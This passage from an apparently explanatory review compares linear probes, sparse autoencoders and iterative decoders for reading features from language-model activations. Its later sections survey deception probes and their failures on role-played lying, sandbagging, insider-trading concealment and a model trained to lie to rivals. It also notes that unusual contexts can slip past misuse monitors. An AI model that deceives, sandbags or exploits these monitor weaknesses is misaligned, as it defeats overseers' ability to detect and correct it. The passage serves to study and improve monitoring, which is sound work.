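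Take the vectors for "cat" and "happy", which have an overlap of 0.5, and a text with coefficients of 1 for "cat" and 0.6 for "happy". Matched filters give 1.3 and 1.1. With a fraction of one half in step 2 and a negligible penalty, the successive estimates are:

| Round | "cat" | "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| limit | 1.00 | 0.60 |

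The estimate for "happy" first overshoots, then falls as the estimate for "cat" improves. FISTA speeds this up with momentum, starting each round slightly beyond the last estimate in the direction of the latest change. After t rounds, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t². Barin-Pacela and colleagues say 100 to 300 rounds are usual.

Iterative hard thresholding replaces the third step with one that keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the user has to choose k.

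Matching pursuit is a greedy search that adds one feature per round. It sets the feature's coefficient to its inner product with what remains of the activation, and never revises it. On the same text, it assigns 1.3 to "cat", because part of that score comes from "happy", and then only 0.45 to "happy". Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the selected coefficients after each choice, and would recover 1 for "cat" and 0.6 for "happy".

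All these methods take far more computation than a linear probe. In the running example, a probe takes 4,096 multiplications in total, while each round of FISTA takes about 4 billion because it compares the remainder with a million vectors of 4,096 entries.

### Learning the dictionary is the bottleneck

The more serious obstacle is that these decoders need the matrix A, also called the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two problems by running FISTA once with the true dictionary and once with a dictionary learned from unlabelled activation vectors. The learning procedure alternates between estimating the coefficients with FISTA and adjusting the vectors to improve the reconstruction. They varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000 and kept 10 active:

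| Decoder | Accuracy on new combinations, up to 500 features | With thousands of features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | about 83% | better than FISTA with a learned dictionary |
| Classifier on a sparse autoencoder's output | no consistent advantage over the probe | no consistent advantage over the probe |
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | about 92% | worse than the probe |
| FISTA with the true dictionary | about 97% | about 97% |

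The last row shows that the information was present at every size. To find out what went wrong in the sparse autoencoders, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the one-step encoders with FISTA. They measured recovery by the average correlation between estimated and true coefficients, after matching each learned feature to a true one. Recovery mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, about the same as with the original encoders, whereas FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Better decoding couldn't compensate for the autoencoders' dictionary vectors, which pointed in the wrong directions.

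With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised recovery by FISTA with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. The autoencoders hardly improved with up to 100,000 examples, and one type got worse. With 5,000 features, neither approach found the right directions, and the average cosine similarity between learned and true vectors was only 0.2 to 0.35. Also with 5,000 features, an autoencoder that had to select 10 features per input selected correctly about 3% of the time.

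Barin-Pacela and colleagues also gave an autoencoder a larger encoder in the three-feature case. The autoencoder reconstructed the pairs from training almost perfectly, but it represented the new pair with combinations from training.

In their simulations, nonlinear decoding did better when the dictionary was known or easy to learn, but with thousands of features the linear probe did better than anything that had to learn a dictionary. The first half of the paper's title, *Stop Probing*, is therefore premature advice for large layers. The simulated layers were also unusually crowded, with 10 active features in 47 dimensions. That is almost nine times as many active features per dimension as in the running example, and close to the most that FISTA can handle.

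A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance of synthetic activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The autoencoders had as many dictionary entries as there were true features, and the right sparsity. Shi and colleagues add that nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones, so autoencoders may miss a rare feature such as deception.

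Vompa compared one-step and repeated decoding in autoencoders that learned their own dictionaries, with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions. One autoencoder stopped after one round, one refined that estimate by iterative hard thresholding, and one used matching pursuit. Vompa varied the number of active features from 1 to 49 and the number of rounds up to 32. It measured how well each autoencoder identified the active features, with and without noise.

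Repeated hard thresholding recovered features that the single round missed. Large gains were possible because the coefficients vary widely. With 10 features active, about one in six has a coefficient below 0.3, which is no larger than the typical interference. A single round can't reliably distinguish such a feature from an absent one, but later rounds can after subtracting the stronger features.

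Matching pursuit works best when the number of rounds equals the number of active features, which the user may not know. Hard thresholding can run for any number of rounds but needs a limit on how many features to keep. Matching pursuit has an advantage when a few coefficients are much larger than the rest, because it can subtract those first with little distortion from the others.

More flexible decoding can also make a learned dictionary worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, autoencoders based on matching pursuit explained more of the variance but identified the true features less well. Their extra steps let them fit accidental overlaps between features.

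### When interference helps

In most of these simulations, interference is an error for the decoder to remove, but it can also help when features occur together, as with "Christmas" and "December". Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that correlated features sometimes merged into one in their toy networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with features taken from real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

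In one simulation, the features are the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input is a passage, and a feature has coefficient 1 if its word occurs in the passage and 0 otherwise. A network compresses the 10,000 coefficients into a few hundred or a thousand numbers and reconstructs them with matched filters, an offset and a ReLU. As in other simulations, the true features are known, but the correlations between them come from real text and training determines their directions.

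The network gave related words similar directions. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", interference from words such as "December" brought the reconstruction closer to the correct value of 1. Interference also helped in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when it was the only word in the input, but the network recovered it fairly well from passages that also mentioned the band's members.

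An idealised case shows how this works. Suppose the coefficients, measured from their averages, vary along no more than d independent directions, and the decoder is the best linear one. Prieto and colleagues show that the interference on feature i then equals

(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²) · zᵢ.

If the squared length of a word's vector is 0.3, the word contributes 0.3 of its coefficient, and the words correlated with it contribute exactly the other 0.7. Short vectors are then enough, so this arrangement suits a network that has few dimensions or that training penalises for large weights. In real text the correlated words supply the rest only approximately, and the ReLU and the offset remove some of the error.

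Correlated interference also lets a linear decoder do better than would be expected if the directions were random. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the twelve month names, although no two of their vectors were at right angles. But in a network with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear recovery with a cut-off of 0.5, while another 4,073 needed the nonlinear decoder. The test probably understates what a monitor could detect, because variance explained is a poor measure of how well rare features can be detected.

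The benefit depends on context. A negative offset keeps the network from reporting "Christmas" in every December passage, but it also lowers the score when Christmas is mentioned. With "Christmas" as the only word in the input, the reconstruction was just 0.2. A threshold that works in familiar contexts may therefore miss a mention in an unusual one, which Vompa calls "Christmas in July". The experiments with new combinations showed the same kind of failure, but here it comes from an arrangement that improves the average result. A misuse monitor would face this problem when an attacker puts a harmful request in an unusual setting.

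### Choices that the researcher has to make

The results depend heavily on how many features are active, which the researchers choose in each simulation. They set it to 10 in most of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, up to 24 in Vompa's tests of matched filters, and about 34 in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model, including the total number of features and the strength of their correlations. They also warn that real networks may have properties that no one has thought to simulate.

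Most of the simulations use random directions, or random directions adjusted to reduce their overlaps. A trained network might arrange its features so that they are easier to read. It might also set its coefficients to compensate for interference, and Vompa tested an ideal case of this. If interference would lower the score of an active feature from 1 to 0, the layer can store the feature with a coefficient of 2 so that the score is still 1. Vompa optimised all the active coefficients together in this way, and matched filters separated active from inactive features better than with ordinary coefficients. It is unknown whether language models do anything similar.

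Experiments on networks trained on board games avoid some of these choices. The rules of chess give the exact state of the board after every move, while training determines how the network represents it. Shi and colleagues report that, on such a network, linear probes scored 0.98 at classifying board properties, where 1 is perfect, and the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11.

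Even when the board state is known, a high probe score needs checking. Probes on a network with random weights reached 0.89 for castling rights, probably because castling rights depend heavily on how far the game has progressed. The network may also represent features other than the board state. Knowing the board state doesn't tell researchers how many of these features are active or how much they interfere with the probe. For a language model, researchers have to estimate both from the activations.

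## Whether language models meet the theory's assumptions

The width d is the only quantity in the theory that we know exactly for a language model, because the developer chooses it. Researchers must estimate the number of features m, the number active at once k, the coefficients and the overlaps. For a monitor with a single target, m hardly matters, and the overlaps in the published dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues examined were only somewhat larger than random. The error rate therefore depends mainly on k relative to d and on how unequal the coefficients are.

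### Why an autoencoder's count is partly a setting

Researchers usually estimate m and k by training a sparse autoencoder and counting its entries. In the Top-K type, the researcher picks k before training, and the autoencoder keeps that many entries per token and sets the rest to zero. Vompa trained such autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 2,560 dimensions, and on a layer of the image model CLIP. It set k to 32 for both, so that number is not evidence of how many features either model uses. Other autoencoders penalize active entries instead of fixing their number, so the count depends on the strength of the penalty.

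Researchers also choose the dictionary's size. Vompa made it four times the model's width, which gives 10,240 entries for Qwen3-4B. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 2,048 entries for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. Anthropic used scaling laws to guide the design of its larger autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain more of the model's features because, as Shi and colleagues note, an autoencoder can split one feature into several entries. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

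A more informative test is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much its prediction loss rises. With 32 entries, Vompa's standard autoencoder raised Qwen3-4B's loss on simple children's stories from 1.98 to 2.08, or 5%. So 32 entries of this dictionary were not enough even for easy text, though how many would be enough depends on how large a rise in loss one accepts.

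### Neurons as features

Another approach needs no trained dictionary. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block whose hidden units are called neurons. An active neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Probes usually read the residual stream too. If each neuron represented one feature, its fixed vector would be the representation vector and its activation the coefficient, and researchers could take both directly from the model.

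Most researchers gave up on this idea because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this kind of evidence. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

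Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts became that way as they developed during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata also compared image models of very different sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. If language models also use coarser features in this way, some false alarms that look like interference may come from a feature that is broader than the target.

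In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different measurement. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output, not only what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They translated each neuron's vector into words with the J-lens, a tool that averages the effects of small changes at a layer over many tokens. Some tokens make this average very noisy, according to *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026).

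The 1% doesn't mean that a neuron would make a clean detector. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Evangelist. The neuron counts as clean because its contribution is the same in both cases, but a monitor for password cracking that relied on it would also fire on discussions of the Bible. A monitor needs the inputs that activate a neuron to have something in common, which is closer to what Cammarata's audit measured.

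### Redoing the example with neuron counts

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder entries. But neurons in current language models are almost never exactly zero, so counting the active ones requires a cut-off. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest activations to zero and measured the effect on the model's loss. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many small MLPs for each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 per layer), the loss rose by 2.9%.

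inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% as a limit and searched for the smallest share of neurons that would stay within it in 23 open models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a further expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With its neurons included in the ranking, the model needed 12% of its active neurons, or about 550 per layer. In the Gemma 3 family, the number summed over all layers rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which has 62 layers and therefore needs about 4,600 per layer on average.

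These counts can replace k in the formula √(k/d) for typical interference. The table treats every counted unit as a feature with coefficient 1 and a random direction, and assumes a matched filter:

| What counts as a feature | Width d | Active per token | Standard deviation of interference | AUROC | Miss rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | above 0.99999 | 0.002% |
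| Autoencoder entries, Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 32 | 0.11 | practically 1 | practically zero |
| Neurons in one layer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 550 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 65% |
| Neurons in one layer, largest Gemma 3 | 5,376 | 4,600 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 89% |
| Neurons in all layers, largest Gemma 3 | 5,376 | 286,000 | 7.3 | 0.54 | 99% |

Linear probes should be either almost perfect or almost useless, depending on what we count. The count in the last row is defensible because the residual stream sums the layers' outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the activations a probe reads near the end may still include the contributions of early neurons.

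The accuracy of real probes rules out the pessimistic rows, at least for the concepts researchers have tested. If a layer had as many equally strong features per dimension as in the fourth row, a matched filter would classify only about 70% of a balanced test set correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B for eight text-classification tasks, with accuracies ranging from 91.6% on one set of Amazon reviews to 99.9% on proceedings of the European Parliament.

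We can also use the formula to estimate interference from the observed error rates. If both classes were equally common and interference caused every error, the interference left after training was as large as that from random features, each as strong as the target, numbering about 300 for the reviews and 55 for the parliamentary texts. Ambiguous texts and wrong labels also cause errors, so the true figures are probably lower. But each label applies to a whole text, and a score for a single token may be noisier. These estimates are of the same order as the 100 features in the running example, but they are for easy concepts that are prominent in the text. Deception may have a much smaller coefficient.

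Neuron counts probably overestimate k because many neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If the 4,600 neurons in a Gemma layer formed 100 groups of 46, and each group wrote in a single direction, k would be 100. The interference relative to a group's signal would then have a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.93.

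Larger models don't clearly have more interference. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons needed in an average layer falls from 1.2 to 0.86 per dimension, but the total over all layers rises from 22 to 53 per dimension. inneratom-ai also found that routing accounts for much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

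### Would readable neurons make probes more reliable?

Even if every neuron represented a single clear concept, a probe on the residual stream would gain little from this directly. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons that all write into the same 5,376 dimensions, so their vectors would have to overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect set of features, the model still writes and reads them through a narrow stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

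So Cammarata could be right about neurons without any change to the bounds for residual-stream probes. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that a layer can have neurons that respond to several features even when the feature directions are at right angles to one another, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. A linear probe would then read every feature without interference.

The overlaps may do little harm if the features rarely occur together. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Turner and colleagues observed many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A large overlap between two such features doesn't make a monitor less accurate on ordinary text, but it could matter if an attacker found an input that activates both.

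Reading neurons directly is a more promising use of Cammarata's result. A layer of the largest Gemma 3 has 21,504 neurons, four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. A probe for a concept with its own neuron would need only one nonzero weight, so other neurons' activity wouldn't affect its score. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, based on what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

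That comparison changes two things at once, because the classifiers also had labels. A fairer test for superposition would be to train the same kind of probe twice using the same labelled texts, once on a layer's neurons and once on its residual stream. If interference in the stream were the main source of errors, the neuron probe should make far fewer.

### A few strong features

The table assumes equal coefficients. Vompa argues that coefficients in language models decay steeply, so that a few active features are much stronger than the rest. The evidence comes from the same three kinds of autoencoder as in the simulations, each with 32 active entries. Vompa replaced the model's activations with each reconstruction and measured the rise in loss:

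| Encoder | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B | Variance explained, Qwen3-4B | Rise in loss, CLIP | Variance explained, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.100 | 99.89% | 0.056 | 70.0% |
| Hard thresholding, 8 rounds | 0.125 | 99.89% | 0.023 | 75.8% |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.132 | 99.88% | 0.026 | 75.8% |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.041 | 99.90% | 0.020 | 76.2% |

In the image model, both kinds of repeated decoding helped about equally. In the language model, matching pursuit cut the damage by more than half, while 8 or 16 rounds of hard thresholding made it worse. Vompa attributes this to a few very strong features in the language model, which favour matching pursuit, whereas the image model's coefficients are more even.

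Vompa also plotted the coefficients and found steep decay in Qwen3-4B, but the plot is weaker evidence than the losses because, as Vompa says, matching pursuit is biased towards steeply decaying coefficients. The test covers only one layer of one language model, on a narrow kind of text.

When feature coefficients decay steeply, a probe can easily detect the strongest features but often misses the weaker ones. Suppose that in 4,096 dimensions the strongest active feature has a coefficient of 1 and each further one is 10% weaker than the one before. The squared coefficients then sum to only 5.3, so the interference has a standard deviation of 0.036. The eleventh feature, with a coefficient of 0.35, is 9.7 standard deviations above zero, more than any feature in the running example. The twenty-first is at 3.4 standard deviations, and a matched filter with a 1% false positive rate misses it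 14% of the time. The thirty-first is at 1.2, and the filter misses it 87% of the time.

Training can recover some of the weak features. If the ten strongest features are the same across texts, a trained probe can cancel them with almost no loss of signal. They supply 88% of the activation's squared length, so cancelling them cuts the interference to about a third and lowers the miss rate for the thirty-first feature from 87% to 14%. If the ten strongest features differ from text to text, a fixed set of weights can't cancel them all, and a decoder that adapts to the input has an advantage. Vompa's tests don't establish which case holds in Qwen3-4B.

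### What the reconstruction leaves out

The residual r is everything the additive model doesn't explain, and the error estimates treat it as noise. Vompa's results suggest that this is wrong for autoencoders. All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, yet the loss rose more than three times as much with one of them as with another. The missing 0.1% must therefore include something the model uses to make predictions. When a few strong features account for nearly all of the variance, an autoencoder can omit many weak ones and still explain 99.9% of it.

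A monitor's target could easily be among the omitted features. If it supplied 0.05% of the squared length in a layer with 2,560 dimensions, a matched filter's output for it would be only 1.1 standard deviations above zero. If a few recurring features supplied 99% of the squared length and a trained probe cancelled them, the output would be about 11 standard deviations above zero. A trained probe can therefore easily read some concepts that contribute very little to the explained variance.

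### Features that are always on, and features that curve

Weak activations are another departure from the theory, which assumes that all but k coefficients are exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which did a little damage. For a probe, these weak activations, from 3,776 neurons per layer, are extra sources of interference. If they averaged a tenth of the strength of the 320 that remained, they would add about 12% to the variance of the interference.

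Dense features, which are active on most tokens, are easier to handle when there are only a few of them. If a dense feature's coefficient is constant, it adds the same amount to every score, and the threshold can offset that. If the coefficient varies, a trained probe can learn to cancel the feature. Thousands of dense features in a layer would be harder to handle, because cancelling each one uses up a dimension. inneratom-ai's smallest Gemma model needs 37.9% of its neurons on each token, so activity in some models is far from sparse by this measure.

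Some concepts don't fit a single direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which models arrange in a ring. Vompa replies to this kind of example that each day is still a point that a linear probe can separate from the others. That is true without noise, but the points on a ring are close together. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. A probe in Monday's direction scores Monday at 1 and Sunday and Tuesday at 0.62. The best threshold is 0.81, so noise of more than 0.19 can push a score across it.

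With the running example's interference, the probe would miss 11% of Mondays and fire on 11% of Tuesdays. For twelve months on a ring, both rates would be 33%. A probe for "some day of the week" would do even worse within that plane, because the seven vectors add up to zero, so no direction in the plane has a positive dot product with all of them. It would need a component outside the plane that all seven days share. These errors come from the shape of the concept and would remain a problem even if m were smaller than d, because ordinary noise would cause the same confusion.

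A 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argued that features with several dimensions would require little change to most research. It argued that it matters more whether a model combines features by adding them and expresses a feature's intensity by scaling its vector. Hewitt's experiments challenge both assumptions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered common language models towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it was added to their activations. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

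These experiments test how a model responds to an added vector, and Hewitt acknowledges that linear probes work well. An optimised vector may also push the activations to values that no text would produce. For monitoring, the result is mainly a warning against extrapolation. A probe's score rises in proportion to the activation along its direction, but the model may not treat twice the activation as twice the concept.

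### Probes against autoencoders on real text

If interference from superposition caused most of a probe's errors, a good nonlinear decoder should do clearly better on the same activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with the eight text-classification tasks. They trained the same kind of logistic classifier on the raw activations, on the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and on coefficients that FISTA, the iterative decoder from their simulations, computed with a learned dictionary. These are the average accuracies on new texts:

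| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations (a linear probe) | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Autoencoder entries | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA coefficients | 92.38% | 95.79% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the classifier on autoencoder entries made 23% more errors than the linear probe. It beat the probe on only one of the eight tasks, news topics, by 0.07 percentage points, which is well within the uncertainty. FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six, but its average advantage over the probe was only 0.17 points, or about 4% fewer errors. The results are averages over three training runs. In Pythia-70M, the same advantage of 0.17 points is about as large as the variation between the probe's runs.

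The theory in favour of nonlinear recovery assumes a decoder that works in several steps and has the true representation vectors. A standard autoencoder meets neither condition, so its poor results don't contradict the theory. It also has to represent everything in the layer with a limited number of entries, without being trained for any particular concept. The classifier can use only the information those entries keep, whereas a linear probe uses the full activation vector and can fit all its weights to one target. If the autoencoder has split the target into several entries, the classifier must also find them all among 16,384, with the same number of labelled texts that the probe uses to fit 2,304 weights.

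FISTA avoids the one-step encoder but still depends on a learned dictionary, which was the weak point in the simulations with thousands of features. Its small advantage could mean that the dictionary is poor, or that interference causes few of the probe's errors on these tasks. A comparison with the true dictionary would show which explanation is right, but nobody knows the true dictionary for a language model. On the parliamentary texts, the linear probe was right 99.94% of the time, so FISTA could barely improve on it.

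The test also doesn't cover new combinations of familiar features, where linear probes did worst in simulations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes did better than autoencoders on texts unlike the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that this shows a failure of autoencoders rather than a success of linear decoding. Their own results on real text are compatible with that argument but don't establish it, because the training and test texts came from the same sources.

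Even a larger gain in accuracy might not justify using FISTA in a monitor. With this dictionary, a hundred rounds would take about 3.8 billion multiplications per token, more than the roughly 2.6 billion Gemma-2-2B uses to process the token.

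## Tests of deception probes

Linear probes are well suited to the classification tasks in the last section, such as sorting product reviews. Deception is harder to detect because whether a statement is a lie depends on the model's knowledge as well as on the text. Published results for deception probes range from almost perfect to worse than guessing. A probe may fail because other features interfere, because it learned something other than deception from its training examples, or because the test labels are wrong.

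### How a deception probe is built

Most of these probes follow a recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation:

1. Give the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world."
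2. Choose a layer, and fit a logistic probe to the activation vectors of the statement's tokens to predict which instruction came first.
3. Score a new response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.
4. Run the probe on ordinary answers to harmless requests, and set the threshold so that 1% of them raise an alarm.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method leaves out each statement's last five tokens. The probe receives the activations for "The blue whale is the", before the model processes "largest" or "smallest". It therefore learns to recognise an instruction to deceive rather than a false statement.

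Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

The recall figures were less reliable than the AUROC figures because recall depends on the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the published recall of 96% on role-playing deception only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe flags an answer when its average score exceeds the threshold, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the harmless answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the harmless answers' average scores instead, recall fell to 73.2%.

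The corrected threshold must have been higher, which is surprising because averages usually vary less than single-token scores. A likely reason is that long answers supply most of the pooled tokens, so a few short answers with high averages barely affect the pooled percentile, even though each counts as a full false alarm.

### The same probe on other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues ran the standard probe on Gemma-2-9B with ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. To find out what affected AUROC, they trained 2,000 probes with different pairs of instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer for only 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the pair of instructions accounted for 71.0%.

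The best pair of instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues picked these pairs after seeing the results. A single pair chosen using separate examples raised it only to 0.721. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained a readable difference between the classes, and the standard probe had learned the wrong weights for reading it. Cues specific to each dataset may account for part of these scores.

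The AUROC of 0.374 is also evidence against diffuse interference. Interference with random signs blurs the two classes together and moves the AUROC towards 0.5. The AUROC falls well below 0.5 only if something systematically raises the scores of honest answers. The result comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation truthfully answers a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lying did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

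The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The deceptive training examples probably contained more invention than the honest ones, because a character who deceives makes things up. A developer could check this by training a probe on honest and deceptive instructions that both ask for fiction. If the false alarms stopped, the original training examples were the cause.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined a deception probe's failure to generalize in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe, trained on role-playing deception, had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging and of 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading tests. Probes trained on the test data but restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most reached 0.869, 0.936 and 0.950.

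They then used labelled test examples to choose a few of those 100 directions, and fitted the weights on the role-playing data alone. With about 14 directions, the AUROC rose to 0.832 on sandbagging, and with about 15 it rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test. Most of the original probe's failure therefore came from the weight it gave to other directions.

Yoo and Skapars think those directions carry cues specific to the role-playing texts, and a language model's descriptions of the directions support this. But geometric overlap could produce the same result. A direction may contain part of the deception feature's vector and part of the vector of another feature that hardly varies in role-playing texts but varies a lot in sandbagging texts. Dropping the direction would then remove much more interference than signal. Making the suspected cues equally common in honest and deceptive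 role-play would stop the probe from relying on them, but it would not remove the interference caused by overlap.

### A truth probe that ranks everything backwards

Jayabahu constructed a case in which the choice of training examples alone can reverse a probe's score. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

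Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it gave a false answer to every rival in the test. He then trained probes to read the true bit from the last layer. Probes trained only on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt reached 1.000 on the same activations in all three training runs.

With allies, the true bit always equals the answer the model should give, so the training labels fit both. Suppose the layer represents the true bit as a feature with coefficient 1 and the prescribed answer as a feature with coefficient c, at right angles to the first. A difference-of-means probe trained on ally prompts has the vector

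b = a(bit) + c · a(answer).

With a rival, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the score is 1 when the bit is 1 and c² when the bit is 0. When c is greater than 1, the probe ranks every rival prompt with bit 0 above every rival prompt with bit 1, even without interference from superposition. In a balanced mixture of ally and rival prompts, the prescribed answer is equally common among prompts with bit 0 and bit 1, so its term cancels and leaves a probe for the bit alone.

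Two of Jayabahu's measurements fit this explanation. In several models, ally-only probes ranked rival prompts correctly in earlier layers and backwards in later ones, where the upcoming answer is likely to be more prominent. At the last layer of four reward-trained models, the ally-only and mixed probe vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, which in the simple model corresponds to a value of c between 1.4 and 1.6.

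Additional honest examples would not have revealed the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with one trained on a different wording. Both were 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples. They may also read a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't just reading a word copied from the prompt. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in that version. Training a mixed probe also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

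### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether larger and more varied training data would make probes work in new settings. Their probes are meant to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which contain a falsehood. Most transcripts contain an honest or dishonest answer, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then a true or false reply.

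They trained four types of probe on nine open models, the largest of which were Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. All four types read the same six layers. The last column gives the AUROC for Qwen3.5-397B on held-out transcripts of the same kinds:

| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it computes the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | the last one | one weighted sum per layer, averaged over layers | 0.925 |
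| MLP | the last one | a network with 256 hidden units per layer, averaged over layers | 0.956 |
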